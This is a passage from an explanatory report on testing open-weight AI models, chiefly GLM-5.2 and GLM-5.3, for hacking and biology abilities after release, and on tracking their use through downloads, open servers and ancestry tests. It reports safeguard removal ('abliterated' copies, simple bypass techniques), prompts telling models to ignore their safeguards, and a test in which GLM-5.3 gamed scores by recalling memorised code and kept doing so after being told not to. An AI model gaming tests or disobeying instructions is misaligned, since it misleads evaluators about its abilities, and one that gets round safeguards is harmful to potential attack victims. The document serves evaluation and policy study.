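OpenAI did not give the other open-weight models in the comparison the same extra training as gpt-oss, so the study probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The release therefore looks safer than the comparison suggested. But Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer asks only whether its model adds much to existing ones, a series of small steps could still lead to very dangerous open-weight models. They recommend considering absolute risk as well.

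Thinking Machines has since reported similar tests for Inkling. Z.AI set a two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the delay alone doesn't show whether the company trained the model towards harm and measured the result.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

If a modified copy of gpt-oss later proved dangerous, OpenAI's tests would have missed the dangerous ability only if the original weights already had it. If the modification added the ability, the company could at most have measured how easily the model could learn it.

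Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as everything it can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. They propose calling further training elicitation if it makes behaviour within that support more reliable, and creation if it brings new behaviour within reach.

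They explain this with a standard formula for training that rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour:

*q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)*

Here *p₀(y)* is the probability that the original model gives answer *y*, *q(y)* is the probability after training, *R(y)* is the reward, and *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training multiplies the original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Raising the rate of correct answers from one attempt in 500 to nine in ten means multiplying the odds by about 4,500, which is possible with a moderate reward if *β* is small. On a test with one attempt per question, this would look like a new ability, although the original model could already give the correct answer occasionally. If the original probability is practically zero, multiplying it by the same factor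 leaves it near zero, and the model needs new information or a way to search for better answers.

Li and Liu don't offer a single way to measure accessible support, and what counts as accessible depends on the budget. A hobbyist couldn't obtain an answer that appears once in a million attempts, but a government perhaps could.

Wei and colleagues kept outside knowledge out of their hacking agent's training, so it is a fairly clear case of elicitation. The biology version of gpt-oss is a mixed case, because removing refusals exposed what the model already knew, but the browser supplied information from the web and the specialist data may have taught it something new. In Iozzo's comparison, GLM-5.1 matched Claude Opus at finding bugs. It has the same base model as GLM-5, so its improvement over GLM-5 came from later training. Without knowing what Z.AI trained GLM-5.1 on, outsiders can't tell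 how much of that ability was already in GLM-5.

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during initial training, which suggests that a short period of fine-tuning mostly brings out what is already there. Some developers try to prevent this by removing dangerous material from the initial training data. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Casper and colleagues report that other teams have reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering. Where filtering works, someone who later trains the model on the missing material adds a capability the model lacked when the developer tested it, so the tests did not miss it.

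If the standard is what users can predictably do, a test in 2026 needed to include web browsers, existing agent software, a $10 run and a few hours of fine-tuning. Developers can't test with software that someone invents two years later, but Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for such improvements with a safety buffer, which means taking protective measures before a model reaches the level the developer considers hazardous.

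Outsiders can judge whether a test was too weak only if the developer explains how it was run. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's abilities leaves out the methods used to elicit them, it is really a claim about a test setup. When a researcher later gets a higher score, knowing the developer's token limits, agent software and training methods helps outsiders see what the developer failed to try.

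## Outside evaluations of open-weight models after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can run the tests that the developer skipped, ran too weakly or kept private. Two releases by Z.ai in the summer of 2026 roughly show how long this takes. The company published GLM-5.2 without any results on hacking. Two months later it announced GLM-5.3, with a warning about the model's hacking ability and supporting scores. AI institutes in the US and Japan then tested both models on the same benchmark.

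### GLM-5.2: an ability the developer had not reported

Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service on 13 June, as Lambert recounts in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (2026), and published the weights three days later. The next day, 17 June, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) ranked the model first among open-weight models on an index of science, coding and professional tasks. The index did not measure whether the model could break into software.

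The first security results took up to nine days. On 25 June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) cited separate evaluations by two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep. In Semgrep's test, GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code at finding flaws, though the lead may have been small. SecureWorld's *Alert* gives Claude Code's score as a range of 32% to 37%, against roughly 39% for GLM-5.2. After finding a flaw, an attacker still needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something the software should prevent.

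The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested that second step. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It checked its setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Its main hacking test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code on web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to write the most powerful exploit it can. The test awards up to 16 points, for results ranging from triggering the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses.

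GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview. It solved 39% of a set of difficult security puzzles, while Opus 4.8 solved 48% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that required real exploits and stated no malicious intent.

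Z.ai had published no results on hacking, safeguards or whether attackers could hijack the model when it worked as an agent. CAISI's findings in these areas were therefore previously unreported, but Z.ai had not necessarily missed a capability. Z.ai did claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that GLM-5.2 could not have seen in training.

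The cover of the CAISI report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out. But the text gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI cannot have published this version before then. Unless there was an earlier version, the report came out at least 31 days after the weights.

In the same month, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gives no exact date, but it says another model's weights were still to be published at the end of July. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst could do to those that need a security expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty.

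The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about as far along as the older Opus 4.5. The institute could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. The network had no defenders, so even a complete attack would not have shown that the model could breach a well-defended network.

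### GLM-5.3: an ability the developer had announced

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported the company's own scores. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, above the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, below Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 exploit-writing tasks, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

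Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, after delaying them for two weeks. It was already public knowledge that the model was good at hacking, so the later evaluations confirmed this and added detail.

The first outside evaluation came from CAISI on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it around four months behind the leading US systems. CAISI measured the model at about 9.8 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, while Z.ai's figure of 54.4% is equivalent to 8.7 points. CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, which may explain the difference.

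Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders since April. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

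Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to models whose weights it keeps private, so it benefits if customers and governments see open-weight models as reckless. But other groups' results support its main findings. In CAISI's July test, Mythos Preview earned 57% of the points on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.3 has since earned 52% to 61%, depending on the tester and the number of attempts. Two other groups also got no refusals when they asked GLM-5.3 to carry out attacks.

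One of the outside evaluators was Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It tested the model on the "patch gap", the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes fixes in its source code before it ships the next version. It describes them there as ordinary improvements (KIberblick, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, 2026), but an attacker who recognises a fix can work backwards to the flaw.

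Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, some simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version came out. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, but gave no other help. The model had to build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

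This went well beyond the scores Z.ai had published. In ExploitBench, the tester gives the model one flaw in one component, whereas here the model chose the flaws itself and had to get past the browser's other protections. For the most recent versions, it combined a flaw from a pending fix with an unpublished one. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay more than $1,000, because Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preparation and early trials. It spent a similar amount on Chrome without success. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports a much lower cost in Anthropic's work, where GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, built a reliable Chrome exploit for $20.40. The two tasks were probably very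 different. Writing an exploit for a flaw that the tester supplies is much easier than getting through every layer of a current browser.

Irregular, the company that had worked with the UK institute on longer test runs, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model did not refuse any of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

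Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the company planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which can reveal what has changed. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though the company had told it not to. A model that does well this way may do much worse on private code it has never seen.

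### A failed test that the testers caught

Japan's AI Safety Institute initially made the opposite error. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute ran Z.ai's GLM-5.3 once on each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks that CAISI had used. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Taken at face value, the result suggested that GLM-5.3 could barely write exploits.

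The institute found from the run records that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. It then changed three settings in the software around the model that controlled whether the software asked the model to reason and whether it passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each step. GLM-5.3 then submitted work on every task, and its average score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 improved too, but only to 3.37. On eight tasks GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level, where an attacker can redirect the program or run any code. GLM-5.2 never did, and Opus 4.8 did once.

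The institute changed all three settings together, so it could not tell how much each one mattered. It also noted that the exploits ran against V8 alone, without the protections of a full browser, and that the model might have seen these published flaws in training.

The corrected figures agree closely with those from Z.ai and CAISI. Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.3 was about 8.7, and CAISI's 21% for GLM-5.2 is equivalent to 3.4 points. The institute had good reasons to suspect its first result. The model was well known, its developer had published a high score, and other groups had already warned about its hacking ability. If an institute got 0.61 for a little-known model with no published scores, it might well report that the model was harmless.

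### Days from release to result

Testing can start before the weights are public if the developer offers the model as a service. On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which included results on ExploitBench. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did not plan to publish Kimi K3's weights until the end of the month, and UK AISI intended to run its full set of tests once it had them.

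The table gives two counts of days, one from the publication of the weights and one from the day the developer first announced the model or gave customers access.

| Model | Outside tester | Results public | Days after weights | Days after announcement or first access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (weights 16 June) | Artificial Analysis, general ability only | 17 June | 1 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Graphistry and Semgrep | By 25 June | 9 at most | 12 at most |
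| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 17 July or later | 31 or more | 34 or more |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | July | 45 at most | 48 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 2 October | 108 | 111 |
| GLM-5.3 (weights 28 August) | CAISI | 17 September | 20 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | 29 September | 32 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | 29 October | 62 | 76 |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | By 29 October | 62 at most | 76 at most |
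| GLM-5.3 | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 30 October | 63 | 77 |
| Kimi K3 (weights due end of July) | UK AISI and CAISI | 23 July | About a week before | Not dated here |

The discovery delay for GLM-5.2 was between nine days and about a month, depending on how much evidence one requires. The companies' early tests showed that the model was good at finding one kind of flaw, and CAISI's tests showed that it could also exploit flaws. Z.ai disclosed GLM-5.3's ability two weeks before publishing the weights, so there was no delay in discovering that the model had it. CAISI took 20 days to confirm the ability, and working out what it meant for browser users took two months.

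These delays are short partly because the testers already knew what to look for. ExploitBench existed before either model came out, and CAISI could run it as soon as it had the weights. An ability that nobody had built a test for would take longer to find, and these two cases don't show how much longer.

Outside evaluations also seem to come later for less prominent models. UK AISI says DeepSeek V4-Pro was released about five months after Opus 4.5, or around April. It published results for both V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 in July, about three months after V4-Pro's release and at most a month and a half after the release of GLM-5.2, the stronger model.

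Some results were out of date when they were published. On 2 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this finding on GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had already been available for five weeks. The institute recognised the problem and published a new assessment four weeks later.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

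UK AISI also measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones by comparing their release dates with those of closed models that scored about as well. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated networks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

CAISI's method combines many tests. It assumes that each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and that the chance of success is

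*P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded results. CAISI can then place a model on a single scale, even if it took only some of the tests, and see when US models reached the same point. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind US models.

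For GLM-5.3, CAISI again estimated a lag of around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated six to seven months using Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Open-weight models seem to be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, so an index that includes more long attacks will give a longer lag.

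Such a lag is averaged over many tasks and can't show whether the next open-weight model will improve as much as the last closed one did. In July, UK AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would repeat the large improvement it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests about four months after that improvement.

Defenders can use the lag to prepare. By February, anyone who knew what Opus 4.6 could do had reason to expect an open-weight model at that level by late summer. They could not have known that it would be GLM-5.2, or that it would arrive in June without any hacking results.

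### Whether many examiners speed up discovery

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that flaws are found sooner when more people can read the code. By the same reasoning, publishing a model's weights should speed up the discovery of its dangerous capabilities.

GLM-5.3 offers some evidence that outside evaluations can reveal more about an open-weight model after its release. Five outside groups published results within 63 days, and most of them added something new. Epoch AI showed what the model could do to a real browser, Irregular found that the model was relying on memory, and the Japanese institute showed how easily a test could fail. Not all of the groups needed a relationship with Z.ai. By contrast, CAISI tested the closed models in its GLM-5.2 report using special versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary researchers can't get.

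But much of this work did not require the weights. Epoch AI paid to use GLM-5.3 through online providers, including Z.ai itself, and none of them blocked the attacks. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was published before the weights were. Outsiders could have run many of the same tests on a hosted model if its provider had been equally permissive.

The main advantage of having a model's weights is being able to modify the model, but the testers did little of this. CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's trained refusals, though it noted that others could. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 exactly as Z.ai had released it. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. None reported anything like the extra training that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI gave gpt-oss before its release.

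Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, said it had reduced the model's hacking ability, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Outsiders could already run ordinary tests through Moonshot's app and API, so Maier (2026) overstates the case in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* by arguing that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were published. But they could not train the model further to see whether the hacking ability came back. Someone has to do that after the weights come out, because running only the standard benchmarks won't show whether further training restores the ability.

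Most testers also spent far less than a serious attacker might. CAISI limited GLM-5.2 to 300 messages for each exploit and the equivalent of about a million tokens for each puzzle. The Japanese institute's runs of GLM-5.3 cost about $17 per task. Epoch AI spent roughly 60 times as much on each version of Firefox and got the most alarming result. Small budgets distort estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones less than they distort estimates of what the models can do. When UK AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as they had under the lower limit.

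Outside evaluators also concentrate on a few models. UK AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight hacking model. That is a sensible use of a small budget, but it leaves most models to whoever takes an interest. Evaluators also repeat each other's tests on the models that get the most attention. CAISI, the Japanese institute and Z.ai itself all ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Their agreement makes the score more trustworthy, but repeating a test can't reveal an ability that the test doesn't measure.

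### Biology and modified copies

All five outside evaluations of GLM-5.3 tested hacking, where a computer can check the result. Testers need biologists, and sometimes a laboratory, to find out whether a model's advice on growing a virus is sound.

CAISI included biology in its GLM-5.2 assessment, but only as a test of refusals. CAISI asked the model sensitive questions and measured how often it answered and how many of the expected keywords its answers contained. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the US models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. Well-known tricks for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed.

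CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model could do badly on this test by giving fluent, detailed instructions that were useless. The results show that Z.ai's safeguards were weaker than US developers' safeguards, but not whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon. SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss came closer to answering that question, but OpenAI arranged them before it published the weights.

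The argument that many outsiders can examine an open-weight model is weakest for derivative models. Versions of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards were already circulating by 30 September, Le Fil IA reported, about a month after Z.ai published the weights. Tests of the original still give some guidance about those copies, but much less about a copy that someone has trained on new material, such as a private collection of exploits. Outsiders can test such a copy only if its maker uploads it and they notice it on a download site.

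## Estimating open-weight use from indirect evidence

Outside tests of what an open-weight model can do don't show how many people use it or what for. Without usage logs, researchers estimate this from public traces such as downloads, modified copies and servers that answer requests from strangers. These traces are fairly good evidence of which models are popular but much weaker evidence of misuse, and none would directly reveal a dangerous capability that earlier tests missed.

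### Downloads

Hugging Face publishes a download count for each model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used these counts to track about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. The models had 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million and Meta's Llama models for 476 million.

These figures count any request for a model's files as a download, even if nobody ever asks the model a question. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that few people use.

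Download counts can also be far too low. A company that downloads a model once and runs it for thousands of customers adds one download. Cloud companies often keep their own copies, and some users get their models from other sites, such as ModelScope.

Longpre and colleagues corrected for some of this with Hugging Face's internal records, which let them count each user at most once a day. In some analyses, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching old models automatically. This makes sense for measuring popularity, but it would hide renewed interest in an old model, for example after someone publishes agent software that makes the model better at hacking.

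About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which can run on an ordinary computer. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other organisations combined, including OpenAI and Z.ai. Z.ai's GLM 4.7 had far fewer downloads than a typical model of its size, yet later GLM models turned out to be the best open-weight models at hacking. An evaluator who chose models by download count would have spent most of the budget on small models and might have skipped GLM.

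Even a perfect count of users would not measure misuse. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, lists what Hugging Face records about each one, including its author, creation date, tags, likes and downloads, but lists no field for what people did with the model afterwards. If one download in 100,000 were by someone planning an attack, a model with three million downloads a month, as gpt-oss-120b had, would have 30 such downloads a month, and no one could identify them from the total.

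### Copies without safeguards

Derivative models are better evidence of their makers' intentions, because the makers often advertise what they changed. In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper reported that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" returned about 7,000 models. Abliterating a model means editing its weights so that it stops refusing requests but keeps its other abilities.

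Such a search finds only models whose makers use those words and upload the result. It may also count one edited model several times if the maker offers it in several sizes or file formats. The 7,000 models are good evidence that people often remove safeguards, but they don't show how many people use the edited models or how many use them to cause harm.

Removing refusals mostly exposes what a model could already do. A public abliterated copy therefore helps discovery mainly by letting researchers test the model without removing the refusals themselves.

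Lambert and Brand counted a model's derivatives using a tag that names each derivative's parent. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on home computers. By February 2026, 69% of the new derivatives they counted came from Qwen models. Even with these exclusions, the count spiked in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam.

Leaving out repackaged copies avoids exaggerating how much people modify a model, but many private users run these copies. Longpre and colleagues found that one repackaging group, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. A developer that looked only at the download count on its own page could therefore miss a large share of its model's users.

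Modified image models have the clearest record of abuse. Casper and colleagues, citing 2025 research by Hawkins and others and work by the Internet Watch Foundation, report that these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People often use Stable Diffusion and FLUX, among other models, for deepfakes. The purpose of a model trained to make sexual images is easier to infer than that of a general chatbot without refusals. But a count of models on public sites leaves out those that offenders share privately, and it doesn't measure how many images anyone has made.

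### Servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting can open it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. Anyone who finds an exposed server can list the models on it.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a 293-day search, carried out with the internet-scanning company Censys, for internet-accessible servers running open-weight models. The search found 175,108 servers in 130 countries. The most common model families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. Nearly half offered models that could use tools, for example to run code. At least 201 servers had a standard set of instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

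According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), the researchers could read the standing instructions of only about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, which is less than 2% of all the models. They had no comparable evidence about the rest, and instructions that could enable harm don't prove that anyone caused it.

Far fewer servers were open at any one time than the total of 175,108. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scanned the internet almost every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses, but only about 13,250 responded on an average day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on just one day. Some machines may have been counted more than once, since internet providers often assign them new addresses.

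Many of these servers may have been doing very little. The most common model was a version of SmolLM2 with only 135 million parameters, and old versions of Ollama remained widespread. After Ollama's developers fixed security flaws, fewer than 3% of the addresses with an affected version later showed an updated one. Xu and colleagues suggest that some people set up a server with a common model and then rarely touch it. The researchers requested only each server's version and list of models and never sent a prompt, so they could not tell how much anyone used the servers.

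Scans like this one miss any server behind a firewall or password. Xu and colleagues also checked only Ollama's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program listens for requests. Censys' earlier *Ollama Drama* searched all ports and found 10,600 Ollama servers, more than a quarter of them on ports other than the usual one. Searches for Ollama also miss models served with other software, such as vLLM.

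Both of the long scans ended before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and the servers they found mostly had models that fit on modest hardware. The scans are therefore weak evidence about who runs the most capable open-weight models. The model names they recorded can also be wrong, because a server's owner can give a model any name.

### Decoy servers

Researchers can set up fake open servers to see what strangers ask of them. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoy Ollama servers that ran for 84 days in the summer of 2026 and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

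About 79% of the requests asked only for the software version or for information about the models. About 56,000 prompted a model, but most of these prompts were trivial, such as multiplying 7 by 8, and were probably meant to check whether the server worked. Visitors tried to download abliterated models 501 times, but the researchers found only 19 prompts that asked for harmful content, such as a recipe for methamphetamine.

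This could mean that people who look for open servers mostly want free computing power, but the 19 prompts are a poor guide to what the same visitors would ask a working model. The decoys had no real model behind them and could answer only a few simple kinds of question. A visitor who wanted help with an attack might have tested a decoy, received a useless reply and left.

The researchers also recorded 172 instructions from visitors telling a model to pretend to be a more capable one, either Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2. These visitors may have wanted to sell access to a small model under a better model's name. An investigator who trusted such a model's description of itself would blame the wrong developer.

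Decoys attract people who use other people's servers. Someone with a good enough computer of their own has no reason to visit one.

### Traffic through hosting companies

OpenRouter passes users' requests to models from many companies through a single API. Its records come closer to measuring use than download counts do, because they count the tokens that models process. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for the ten open-weight models with the most traffic. Chinese models' share of this traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. By January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% and Xiaomi 27%.

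Meta's share fell from 37% to zero over the year to January 2026, but this only means that no Llama model was still in the top ten. Llama models were four of the ten most common models in the scan by Xu and colleagues, and they still accounted for about a tenth of new derivatives on Hugging Face.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give these figures. Lambert and Brand think the available measures of use are broadly consistent. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because its users and its choice of models are limited, and its figures favour models that people can't easily reach through another API. The measures consistently show that Chinese models overtook American ones, but they differ on individual developers, as Llama shows. To estimate how many people could be using one dangerous model, a researcher needs a reliable figure for that model, and the measures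 are least consistent for individual models.

Token counts are also a poor measure of the number of users. An average run of Niels Provos's bug search with GLM 5.1 used 27 million tokens, as many as 27,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. A few people running agents can therefore produce as much traffic as many people chatting.

OpenRouter's figures cover only models that someone hosts for others, so they leave out requests to a model on a private machine. The companies that handle the hosted requests may be able to inspect them, but the published statistics give only totals.

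### Users who leave almost no trace

Each of these methods relies on people doing something in public. A hobbyist who uploads an abliterated model, leaves a server open and tries other models through OpenRouter could appear in every count. But someone planning a serious attack can download a model once and then disconnect the computer from the internet. The only trace may be one download among millions, or none if the person got the file from an acquaintance.

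CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made a similar point in an early analysis of open models. Sites such as Hugging Face make it easier to track who develops and modifies models, but oversight depends on users disclosing what they do, which malicious users won't do.

Combining the methods doesn't solve the problem, because they all miss careful private users. If downloads, derivatives and hosted traffic all show that a model is popular, it probably is, but finding little sign of misuse in all of them is much weaker evidence that misuse is rare.

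### Tracing a model's ancestry

Researchers can use provenance methods to tell which open-weight model a renamed or modified model came from. Ancestry tests, unlike watermarks, need no preparation by the developer.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during writing | The software that selects each word leaves a statistical pattern in the text | Anyone who runs their own copy can switch it off |
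| Watermark trained into the model | The model has an unusual behaviour that the developer can test for | Common modifications can make it undetectable |
| Pattern in the weights | The developer makes tiny changes to the weights and later looks for them | It can survive many attempts at removal, but not always a combination of them |
| Ancestry test | A tester checks whether two models' weights are too similar to have arisen separately | It works poorly for models with several parents |

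An ancestry test is possible because training starts from random numbers. There is no reason for the weights of two separately trained models to match position by position. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent.

To check whether a resemblance could be due to chance, a tester can randomly shuffle the internal units of one model. This breaks any position-by-position match with the other model but doesn't change what the shuffled model computes. The tester does this, say, 99 times, measuring the similarity after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order has only a 1 in 100 chance of giving a closer match than all 99 shuffles.

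Watermarks often fail without a deliberate attack. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or removing some of its weights can make a watermark undetectable. Quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory, can do the same. Most people who run models at home quantise them anyway, so they could erase a watermark without knowing it was there. SentinelLABS found that 72% of the formats on open servers stored weights in four bits.

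Distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers, is harder to trace. The new model can learn many of the same abilities, but its weights may have no direct relation to the original's, so most ancestry tests can't connect the two. Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that needs only a model's answers and might help here.

Checking every model on Hugging Face against a single suspected parent would take more than two million comparisons. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded models released in 2025, including gpt-oss and GLM-4.5, though some developers may have used such methods without reporting it.

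If evaluators found a dangerous capability in one model, ancestry tests could identify unlabelled derivatives that probably have it too. A watermark in a public model can identify the model but not the person using it, because everyone downloads the same file. A developer that approved each download individually could mark each copy differently, but the release would no longer be fully open.

### Abuse of hosted models as a guide

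Tse and colleagues, writing for Concordia AI and Z.ai, suggest that an open-weight developer can also learn about use it can't see by looking at how people abuse comparable proprietary models and inferring that others are misusing downloaded models in similar ways. They recommend monitoring derivatives on public sites and sharing warnings between companies as well. They acknowledge that these measures don't restore the developer's view of private use, but think the measures can reveal kinds of misuse.

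Abuse of hosted models is a reasonable guide to what people are likely to try with open-weight models, which usually match the abilities of closed ones within months. After Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that used Claude, for example, any open-weight developer had good reason to test its next model on long attacks.

The method also works when the same people use both hosted and open-weight models, which is how Anthropic learned of the Malian surveillance system that ran on local models. But the consultant who built it carelessly did the sensitive work on a hosted model, and others may be more careful.

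A developer that hosts its own open-weight model can make an even better comparison, because its API customers and the people who download the model use the same original weights. Z.ai, for example, can see how customers use GLM-5.3 through its API. Any difference between the two groups comes from who the users are, how they have modified the model and how much computing power they have.

Abuse seen on hosted models is a poor guide to the total amount of misuse. Suppose 1,000 people want help with a prohibited task, and 800 of them use a hosted model while 200 run an open-weight model themselves. The hosted provider then improves its classifiers, and 500 of its 800 users switch to the open-weight model. The provider reports that abuse has fallen by more than 60%, from 800 people to 300, but misuse of the open-weight model has risen from 200 people to 700. If the open-weight model's developer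 relied on the provider's figures, it would conclude that misuse was falling when much of it had moved to the developer's own model.

This kind of error is most serious when people choose open weights to avoid being seen. Synthetic child abuse images are the clearest example. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where they are unlikely to be detected. Logs from hosted image generators would therefore leave out many of these offenders.

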